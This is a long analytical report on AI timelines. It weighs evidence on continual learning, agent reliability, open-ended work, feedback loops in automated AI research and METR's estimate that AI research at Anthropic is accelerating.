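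Heads of AI companies have made more accurate predictions recently. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote 80% of the company's own code. That is later than Amodei predicted, and it covers only one company, which makes coding tools.

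Pessimists have mostly been wrong about what models could do on tests, and optimists about when AI would replace people at work. Both groups can be wrong at once because a system can pass a test years before employers trust it with a job. Transformative AI, as this report uses the term, requires changes in the world, so the optimists' errors matter at least as much as the pessimists' for predicting when it will arrive.

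### Which predictions people remember

The best-known lists of failed pessimistic predictions come from people who believe in short timelines. Todd wrote two of them, his review and the 80,000 Hours article. Such lists naturally feature limits that models have overcome. A fair test, which nobody seems to have done, would start with every weakness that critics named in, say, 2022, and count how many remained in 2026. Those weaknesses would include Marcus's complaints about trustworthiness and the inability to keep learning on the job.

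Sceptics who change their minds, as Karpathy did, get more attention than those who are still right, such as people who doubted that AI could run a shop. Benchmarks also tend to consist of tasks that a program can score, which are the tasks that reinforcement learning improves fastest. The record of forecasts about benchmarks therefore probably makes sceptics' judgment of AI in general look worse than it has been.

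### How much one real limit would matter

Even a perfect record of failed pessimism would leave considerable uncertainty, because short timelines need AI to get past every limit in turn. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of an event from a short run of cases, gives a rough idea. If *n* predicted limits in a row have failed to stop progress, and we knew nothing in advance about how often such predictions come true, the chance that the next *m* will all fail too is

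(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Suppose we count the six episodes from LeCun's table to the agents of 2025, and critics identify one serious new limit a year from 2027. The chance that none of the new limits stops progress is 7/11, or 64%, by the end of 2030, and 7/16, or 44%, by the end of 2035. If we count only four episodes, because the worries about text and pretraining overlap and so do those about GPT-5 and agents, the chances fall to 56% and 36%.

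These percentages are only illustrative. The rule assumes that every prediction has the same chance of being right, which is clearly false, and some warnings repeat earlier ones. It also leaves out what we know about each limit. A forecaster who finds the argument about new drivers convincing should give higher numbers, and one who thinks the chip shortage expected around 2030 will be hard to overcome should give lower ones.

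A limit that is eventually overcome can still make a ten-year forecast wrong. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks could do very little, and doubted that more complex ones would do much better. They were too pessimistic about the complex ones, but enthusiasm for neural networks cooled for over a decade. Deep learning took off only about forty years after their proof, when researchers combined ideas from the 1970s and 1980s with far more data and computing power.

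## Learning on the job, reliability and open-ended work

Three weaknesses of current systems could cause a delay of that kind. Language models don't learn from their work after release, they make too many mistakes over long tasks, and they do poorly when nobody can specify the task or quickly check the result. If developers can fix these by doing more of what they already do, the trends behind short timelines can continue. But if one of them needs a new idea, the date of transformative AI depends on when somebody has that idea, which can't be predicted by extrapolating trends.

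### Why models don't learn from their work

Developers fix a model's weights, or parameters, before they release it. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a chatbot that seems to remember a user is reading notes from a separate database, and nothing the user tells it changes the weights. Changing them is risky because a network spreads its knowledge across all of them, so training on something new overwrites some of the old. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, for over 35 years. People forget more gradually, partly because the brain stores new memories in one region, the hippocampus, while the neocortex changes slowly. Continual learning is the ability to keep adding knowledge and skills as people do.

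In a widely read June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models' inability to learn on the job is a huge obstacle. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts and pick clips for his show. They did the work about half as well as he wanted and never improved, whereas his human editors had noticed what he and his audience liked and become very good. A user can only rewrite the model's instructions, which Patel compares to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong.

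He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He also said he would bet at even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it would be able to learn any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel applies the argument to AI companies, which pay for large numbers of practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. If models will soon learn such things on the job, he says, this is a waste of money, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. He gives the example of a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that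 nobody would build a training pipeline for one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task, when a person can learn both on the job.

The example is more convincing than the dilemma. Even if each copy could learn a common skill on its own, training the skill once and copying it to every user would be cheaper. Patel grants this for skills like using a browser, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. The practice environments may also pay for themselves within a year or two, so buying them is weak evidence of what a company expects by 2030.

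### Longer contexts and written notes

Dario Amodei gave the main reply in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that models do learn within a session from the text they are given, and that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. Anthropic's programmers rarely complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at the company, he said, because it can read the code at the start of each task. He thought that pretraining, RL and this in-context learning "may just be enough" for the systems he expects, and he saw a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two.

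Patel answered that programming is unusual because a codebase records most of what a programmer needs to know, and few other jobs have such a record.

To hold six months of an employee's thoughts, a model would need a context roughly nine times longer than the longest that Transformer mentions. 80,000 Hours equates a minute of human thought with about 300 tokens, so six months in a job, or about 1,000 working hours, comes to 18 million tokens. The longest contexts that Transformer mentions hold about 2 million. The increase seems modest, and a model would probably need less, since most of what passes through an employee's mind in six months isn't worth keeping. But Patel noted that the quality of a model's work gets worse in very long contexts. Amodei attributed this to training on shorter contexts than the model later has to handle, and described fixing it as an engineering problem, not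 a research problem.

The easier substitute for learning on the job is to have the model write notes. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the session summary left out the reason for it. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a blog essay from the summer of 2026, describes a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which the scaffolding inserts text files from large collections when they seem relevant, though sometimes they aren't.

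Notes seem to work better for facts than for skills. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that compressing the context made models more efficient but did little to help them learn new tasks. This is roughly what one would expect from the saxophone comparison.

### Updating the weights

The other approach is to let experience change the model. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested the simplest version on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They taught it twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Then they asked new questions about the first nineteen. Some only required the model to repeat a fact, while others required it to use one, for instance to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

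| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Distillation from a copy that could see the fact, using the copy's answers | 13% |
| Distillation from such a copy, using the learner's own answers | 27–31% |
| 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences | 46% |

For comparison, the original model scored 91% when the researchers simply put the fact in its prompt, although they graded that test more generously.

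Whether the model remembered a fact depended little on how the researchers taught that fact and much more on how they taught the facts that came after it. In a second experiment, with ten later facts, the model correctly answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact if the later ones were taught as repeated statements, and 44–48% if they were taught as varied examples. The model also kept a trace of facts it seemed to have forgotten. When it failed every question about a fact taught by repetition, a sentence stating that fact typically still had 69% of the extra probability that training had given it.

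So a good deal of the forgetting comes from crude training data, which developers know how to improve. But the best method lost more than half after twenty facts, and a new employee hears more than that on the first morning. A technique meant to keep successive updates from interfering with each other hardly helped (46.7% against 44.4% on the harder questions).

Tests on small models may also overstate how well the method works, since larger models forget more, according to research cited in *CLaaS* (2026). RL seems to cause less forgetting than older kinds of training. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes this pattern, which fits the second and third rows of the table. RL was also the best method for keeping up with changed facts in the experiments on context compression, but it was sensitive to noisy rewards. Almost all rewards in a workplace are noisy, since a manager's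 praise, for example, may refer to last week's report rather than the current one.

Google has tried changing the network itself. Its Nested Learning method makes the weights in some layers change quickly and those in others change slowly, imitating the brain. The test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was "not a breakthrough" and probably just made the model forget a little less. Google didn't test whether HOPE could learn new skills in a realistic setting.

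Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's June essay that the gap is a matter of degree. He argued that people learn at work mainly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like RL. Current models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he saw them improving at both. An *AI 2027* forecaster expected a makeshift form of on-the-job learning first, with a company fine-tuning its model on recent work every week and later every day. He gave a 50% chance of proper on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, mainly because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

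Sholto Douglas of Anthropic went further and predicted a satisfying solution to learning on the job during 2026, but by that summer agents still relied on text files. Patel expects companies to release partial versions soon and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. The experiments so far fit Patel's expectation of slow, uneven gains better than Douglas's prediction, though they are weak evidence of what larger companies have tried in private.

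### Reliability

Failing to learn matters more if a system keeps making mistakes. Small errors added up quickly in the 20-step hotel booking. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, mistakes are independent, and any mistake makes the task fail, the agent completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ.

Suppose the booking would take a customer an hour, checking the agent's work takes 15 minutes, and she makes the booking herself if the agent has failed.

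| Success per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | Her average time for the 20-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | almost 0% | 68 minutes |
| 95% | 36% | under 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | 26 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 16 minutes |

At 90% reliability per step, the agent takes more of her time than it saves. It breaks even at about 93%, and at 99% it saves her more than half an hour on every booking. If the hour and the 15 minutes stay the same, a 200-step task breaks even only at a reliability between 99% and 99.9% per step.

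An agent can become more reliable without making fewer mistakes if it learns to correct them. One that errs on 10% of its steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten errors has an effective success rate of 99% per step. Reasoning models presumably gained some reliability this way when they learned to check their work.

The same formula links reliability to time horizons. The number of steps an agent can complete at a given success rate is roughly proportional to one divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can handle. A time horizon that doubles every four months is therefore consistent with errors per step halving every four months. On that reading, a tenfold cut in errors would take about thirteen months and require no new discovery.

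But one of the formula's predictions doesn't hold up well. If mistakes happen at random, the tasks an agent completes half the time should be about three times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the rough fit to its published success rates gave a ratio of four in March 2026 and eight in October. Agents were failing on short tasks far more often than random mistakes would explain.

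The likely reason is that an agent fails some tasks on every attempt, as METR found with GPT-5. Extra attempts can make up for random mistakes if someone can recognise a good result, but they don't help with a task the agent can't do.

An employer could tolerate an AI that fails at some tasks if it were clear in advance which ones. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis argues that it isn't. A person who can do one task can nearly always do a very similar one, but a language model may do the first very well and fail the second. He takes this as a sign that models have learned many separate solutions and little that connects them. Faster gains at 50% success than at 80% are consistent with his view, but they would also appear if researchers had started giving agents more unusual tasks.

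### Work that nobody can quickly check

80,000 Hours, which on balance expects AGI fairly soon, sets out what it considers the best argument against that view. On this argument, AI will probably become superhuman at well-defined tasks, including much of mathematics and coding, but may still struggle with work that is vague, long and full of local context. Such work has no quick test of success, so developers can't use it for RL, and the internet contains few records of it. It makes up a large part of most professional jobs. Software engineers, for example, spend much of their time deciding what to build and coordinating with colleagues.

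If coding is half of an engineer's work and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer becomes only 1.8 times as productive. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the engineer's productivity. For a tenfold gain, the work that AI can't speed up would have to shrink to less than a tenth of the job. On this view, even a brilliant AI remains a tool, with people as the bottleneck.

Patel has since widened the problem by arguing that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he uses this condition to explain why AI has been slower to master ordinary computer use than coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but they can't practise on Amazon's real checkout page because Amazon would block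 them.

If each of the 1.6 million attempts in Cheng and colleagues' mathematics training had been a two-hour office task, running them one after another would have taken 365 years. Running them in 10,000 simulated offices at once would have taken about thirteen days. A model training in one real office could not feasibly make that many attempts, so it would have to learn from far fewer examples.

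Simulated offices are a realistic way for AI to practise computer use. Patel expects rapid progress once AI can build convincing copies of common software. Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had already risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. But nobody can simulate a court case, an election or the first five years of a company well enough for AI to practise on it thousands of times. The companies are betting that skills from millions of smaller tasks will carry over to these larger ones. Patel calls this an open empirical question, which seems right.

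There is some evidence that AI is improving at messier work, but not much. Besides METR's messier tasks, 80,000 Hours points to rapidly rising scores on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic knowledge work. It also quotes Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds. In January 2026 he said that an AI analysis was insightful for a few sentences and then "all garbage". By May, he said, agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with PhDs weeks or months. But Griffin is one customer in a field rich in data, and a benchmark includes only tasks that someone has written down and found a way to grade. Neither source covers the work that worries sceptics most.

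### A lower level or a slower rate

80,000 Hours mentions two sceptical claims, which lead to very different dates for transformative AI. AI may be so far behind at open-ended work that several more years of progress won't be enough, or it may be improving more slowly at such work than at other tasks.

Suppose AI can do well-defined tasks of three hours at 80% success, as in September 2026, but open-ended tasks of only 11 minutes. The 11-minute figure is between Naam's estimates for real research tasks at Google and at OpenAI.

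| Kind of work | Doubling time | Reaches month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined | 4 months | August 2028 |
| Open-ended, same rate | 4 months | December 2029 |
| Open-ended, half the rate | 8 months | spring 2033 |
| Open-ended, a third of the rate | 12 months | summer 2036 |

Starting out sixteen times worse delays the date by sixteen months. Also improving at half the rate delays it by more than three further years, and improving at a third of the rate puts it near the end of the ten-year window. People who point out how bad AI is at some job are usually describing its current level, which by itself is a modest reason for longer timelines. Whether AI was equally bad at that job a year ago matters more for a forecast.

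Two short series of measurements conflict on this. Results on METR's messier tasks suggest equal rates of improvement, but the 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks barely moved in seven months.

### Whether a discovery is needed

Some sceptics think no rate of progress will be enough, because present methods lack something necessary. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six missing pieces: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That is hard to reconcile with the growth in time horizons, at least for reliability. The claim is better supported for data efficiency. Ilya Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this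 a very fundamental problem.

Optimists reply that training is a one-time cost. A model may need a million times more examples than a person, but the company pays for them once and spreads the expense over billions of conversations. They say what matters is how quickly the model learns within a session, which has been improving. This argument works for any skill that a company can teach in advance, which rules out the macrophage example.

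Ruthenis expected in early 2025 that known methods would fall short and that someone would find a different approach in 5 to 15 years. Some of his evidence is now outdated. He wrote that game-playing agents got stuck in loops, but Claude Fable 5 has since finished *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours from screen images alone, which 80,000 Hours puts at about human level. He also wrote that the rest of his predictions might be invalid if AI solved mathematics. It hasn't, but it has come much further than he expected.

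Yann LeCun also thinks that text alone can't teach a model how the world works, yet 80,000 Hours notes that in 2025 he spoke of AGI in "several years". Even if AGI requires a new discovery, that discovery could come soon.

80,000 Hours estimates that advances as fundamental as the Transformer arrive about once a decade. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is 33% in the four years to the end of 2030 and 63% in the ten years to the end of 2036. If only half of such advances would supply the missing ability, the chances of getting one that does fall to 18% and 39%. There are far more researchers now than when the Transformer appeared, which should raise these figures, but they may already have found the easier ideas.

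A method that let a program learn from experience as efficiently as a person, with no more computation, might have sudden effects. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 calculations in a lifetime, so a training run of 10^27 would amount to more than 3,000 lifetimes, and the hardware to make such a program vastly superhuman would already exist. He infers that human-level learning efficiency will either come late or require much more computation than the brain uses. He expects AI companies to compensate with large amounts of practice and by copying what one model learns to all the others, and to automate their own research before any model learns as efficiently as the best people do.

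## The claim that automating AI research is enough

Greenblatt expects companies to automate AI research before any model learns as efficiently as a person. If they do, the other weaknesses might not last long, because many copies of the automated researchers could work on continual learning and reliability at once. On this argument, AI only has to do AI research well for progress to speed up, even if it is still worse than people at other things. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* identifies this as the premise of both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*.

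A forecaster who accepts this claim can think that AI will still be bad at running a shop in 2030 but expect transformative AI soon afterwards. 80,000 Hours thinks that a feedback loop in AI research could produce three to five years of progress in less than one year.

### Why software research is a good target

"Software" here means everything that improves AI except the chips, including training algorithms, training data and scaffolding. All of this work happens on computers, and much of it resembles the coding and mathematics that models do best. An agent can often test a change on a small model within a day.

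AI companies also have complete access to the workplace they want to automate. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that when an agent fails at a research task, the company can study what went wrong and build demonstrations, tests and practice environments for that task. It can't easily do the same for tasks in a hospital or a law firm.

But Forethought concedes that there is far less data showing good research taste than good code. If skills learned through reinforcement learning don't carry over well, companies may have to construct training data for most parts of the research process, perhaps by recording their researchers' screens. So it could take a long time to reach the threshold, even if progress is very fast afterwards.

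Forethought sets the threshold at the point where a company would make about as much progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. Because people and AI have different strengths, both together might then make about ten times as much progress as the people alone.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists who study innovation often assume that progress depends on how much effort researchers put in and how hard new ideas have become to find. Applied to AI, this gives

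growth rate of A = A^(−β) × E^λ

where

- A is the quality of the software, measured so that a doubling is worth as much as running twice as many copies of a model on the same chips;
- E is research effort;
- λ sets how much extra effort helps, so that at λ = 0.7 twice the effort makes software improve 1.6 times as fast;
- β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, so that at β = 0.5 each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% if effort stays the same.

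With human researchers, E depends on hiring. If effort grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio, r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

Once AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort. If software improves enough to run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, E doubles along with A. The growth rate is then A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1.

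The table compares two cases with r values taken from past research, 1.4 from image recognition and 0.8 from computer chess. The other inputs are invented. In both cases, λ is 0.7 and the first doubling of software after full automation takes two months.

| | r = 1.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 13% shorter | 13% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 17 days | 6 months |
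| Time for 10 doublings (1,000-fold) | 12 months | 37 months |
| Time for 18 doublings (about 260,000-fold) | 14 months | 10 years |

At r = 1.4, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings within 15.5 months. That can't happen, so r must fall below 1 at some point before then. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, say that accelerating growth is always just one part of an S-shaped curve. Their example is the human population, whose growth accelerated for a long time. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion.

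How quickly growth accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β, which r alone doesn't determine. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through a case where the gap is 0.39 and the growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. With the table's gap of 0.2, a tenfold rise would take nearly 17 doublings.

Progress can also be very fast when r is below 1. In the table, software still improves a thousandfold in about three years, compared with more than six at today's rate of threefold a year. This supports Convergence Analysis's point that transformative AI could arrive by 2035 even if the loop does not accelerate. For a ten-year forecast, the size of the initial speed-up can therefore matter as much as r.

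### Estimates of r

Davidson and colleagues collect estimates of r from several fields.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training efficiency | about 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 |

These figures cover only gains in efficiency. AI research also produces models that can do new things, which raises r considerably. However, r is lowered by the limited supply of compute for experiments. Accounting for both gives an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. A separate review of the evidence gives 0.5 to 2. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the software loop has about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

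The estimates are weak because nobody has good historical data on research effort, and because chess programs may be a poor guide to language models. It is also hard to separate the effect of researchers' work from the effect of the extra chips they received. A crude estimate from OpenAI's staff growth is that efficiency doubled twice each time the workforce doubled, which makes r about 2. If half of that progress came from having more chips for experiments, r is only 1, and the model no longer predicts acceleration.

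*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay from Epoch AI, attributes the disagreement among experts to this lack of strong evidence. One reader replied that existing machine-learning research probably covers the relevant data already, and that it would be more useful to study what stops AI from doing the real tasks involved, such as its need for large amounts of data and its trouble with unfamiliar problems.

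### The limit on partial automation

The feedback model assumes that AI does all the research. Until then, the parts that people still do hold back the rest. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up as

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it makes that share. For the engineer whose coding became ten times faster, p is 0.5 and s is 10, which gives 1.8.

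| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so progress might speed up only modestly for years and then very suddenly. This means that a company's high figures for AI-written code don't show that the feedback loop is about to start. The last tasks to be automated will probably be the ones that are hardest for AI, such as choosing which large experiments to run.

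The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. If writing code takes almost no time, researchers can switch to projects that need a lot of code and little judgement, and the overall gain will be larger than the table shows. 80,000 Hours cites modelling by the AI Futures Project in which making coders 20 times as productive is enough to start a noticeable acceleration in AI progress. If coding is half the job, Amdahl's law gives a gain in research output of only 1.9 times, so the acceleration might be small at first.

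### Whether thinking can replace chips

Fully automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that software can improve at an accelerating rate without more hardware. The automated researchers also run on chips, so a company that adds more researchers may have to cut back on experiments.

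How serious this is depends on how easily labour can replace compute. A common formula in economics for combining two inputs is

research output = (s × L^ρ + (1 − s) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where

- L is labour and K is compute, both set to 1 at today's level;
- s is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1;
- ρ sets how easily one replaces the other, with 1 meaning that they are perfectly interchangeable and negative numbers meaning that each needs the other.

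If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour can raise output to at most (1 − s)^(1/ρ) times today's level. With s = 0.5, that ceiling is twice today's output if ρ = −1 and 32 times if ρ = −0.2. Nobody knows ρ for AI research well enough to choose between these values, though the first would barely change the speed of progress and the second would speed it up greatly. At the ceiling, research effort would stop growing, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

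The ceiling also depends on which input is scarce today. If labour has a weight of 0.9, the ceiling at ρ = −1 rises from twice today's output to ten times. Labour may be the scarcer input, since the number of AI chips has been growing faster than the number of AI researchers.

Extra labour can make better use of each chip. 80,000 Hours imagines models that read all the literature, generate thousands of ideas and test them automatically in small experiments. A good researcher also notices sooner that an experiment has failed and stops it. But small experiments can miss important ideas. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller in small training runs, so a small enough experiment could have made one of the most important ideas in the field look unremarkable.

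Forethought takes this problem seriously, although it expects acceleration on balance. It suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if the compute for training runs stopped growing. That would halve r, which Forethought says could "very plausibly" block a software explosion. The estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and r would have to be above 2 today to stay above 1 afterwards. The 1.2 already partly allows for scarce experiments, so halving it may count part of the problem twice. Still, this objection is stronger than the general worry that ideas get harder to find, which the model already includes through β.

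### Whether automated researchers would run out of data

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly produce superhuman ability in other fields. He argues that models get good at what they practise, and AI companies have no way to let them practise most jobs. Programmers leave their work online as code, while negotiators and company founders leave mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on those to training the game-playing system AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. In his view, a more efficient learning algorithm doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

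He also doubts that companies could simulate the data. Researchers in a data centre would have trouble checking whether a simulation was accurate, and even ordinary automatic grading is unreliable. On SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up which of two new products customers will prefer before they have chosen. An AI that improved itself in isolation would therefore get better at its tests without getting better at the jobs the tests are meant to represent. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

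Forethought replies that Reed's argument applies to trained models, not to the methods that train them. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can train a network to master either game. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people can use it to learn string theory. Automated researchers could develop a method that learns from few examples and check that it carries over from coding to unrelated software, such as accounting systems or computer games, before using it in real workplaces.

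AI would then need little real data. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in each job. For work specific to one person's role, it would have to shadow that person. Companies might refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors, but Forethought expects many to accept exclusive deals in which the resulting AI works only for them. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

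Forethought is right to distinguish a trained network from its learning method, but the reply assumes that the automated researchers will invent a far more efficient learner. Experiments so far on teaching models new facts one at a time show that much is still missing. Recordings would also teach AI how people do a job, but not which of their decisions turned out well. A director's choice of market may take five years to pay off, and no learning method can use that result sooner. Reed's objection is strongest for strategy, politics and management, and weaker for office work, where someone can judge the result within days.

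A lack of data could also slow the research loop itself. Forethought points out that models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A technique that AI invents will have no such literature, so AI may be worse at using its own inventions than at using ours. Companies also improve models with demonstrations by human experts, who can't demonstrate skills that no person has.

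Forethought expects these problems to slow each step, but still expects each step to be faster than the last. If every doubling in the r = 1.4 example took 50% longer, ten doublings would take 17 months instead of 12. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

### From better AI research to a transformed world

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, think that broad automation of the economy matters more than automated research. 80,000 Hours summarises a similar argument, that much innovation comes from learning by doing, as when a factory finds a cheaper process by running it, so millions of AI researchers without bodies might discover less than expected. Robots would have to do much of the work first, and robotics lags behind.

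The disagreement is more about how growth would accelerate than about whether it would. Davidson and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu's own 2023 work for the claim that an economy with fully automated labour would have increasing returns. Twice as many robots could build twice as many robots, and with any improvement in robot technology, output would more than double.

Davidson and colleagues also describe two hardware loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. They think each is more likely than the software loop to accelerate.

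| Loop | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 50% | – |
| Better chip design | about 65% | about 75% |
| More chip production | about 80% | about 90% |

The combined chances are higher because the r values add. If software has an r of 0.7 and chip design has an r of 1.5, the two together have 2.2, so weak returns to software research wouldn't prevent acceleration. But r doesn't include the time it takes to build anything. A better algorithm can run on existing chips the same day, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first, and the chip-production loop needs robots that can build the factory. The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start, so arguments for short timelines focus mostly on the software loop.

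The last step in the argument is that superhuman AI research would lead to effects like those of the industrial revolution. 80,000 Hours expects automated researchers to produce breakthroughs in robotics, and robots could then automate enough physical work to bring a century of scientific progress in a decade. A version of Amdahl's law applies to this step too. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years, four to find and design the drug and six to test it in patients. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the medicine still takes 6.4 years. Better AI might also improve the trials by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, but measuring a drug's effects on patients over three years would still take at least three years.

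80,000 Hours thinks that most of these obstacles can eventually be overcome but could delay AGI until the late 2030s. The delay would be shortest for software, finance and other work already done on computers. A company with superhuman AI researchers could transform those industries while farms, building sites and hospitals changed much more slowly.

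## How much of AI research AI now does

No company has automated researchers of that kind yet, but AI already does part of the research at the leading companies. Outsiders can't easily tell how large a part, because the companies hold most of the evidence. In November 2026, METR published an estimate for Anthropic after getting unusually broad access to the company's internal data. Several forecasters then moved their dates for automated AI research to 2027.

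### METR's measurement

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. METR staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and records of how employees used AI, and interviewed about fifteen people.

The main number comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so they gained about as much in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years. From all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be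 surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower than the Anthropic estimate because Anthropic's early scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

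A company's scores can also rise faster because it is catching up with the leader. The best public score on Epoch AI's own index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, with no clear change in late 2025. A company that started the year five points behind the leader and finished level would gain 20 points, a third more than the leader, even if nobody's research had sped up. To finish level after gaining 1.9 times as much as the leader, it would have had to start 13 or 14 points behind, which is nearly a year of progress. Catching up probably explains some of Anthropic's result, but only a very large gap could explain all of it.

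The estimate also depends on models that the public can't test, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with the model), and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation.

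METR lists reasons it might be wrong in either direction. AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a figure it reached partly by elimination. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think any of them could have sustained it for so long. METR does think that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

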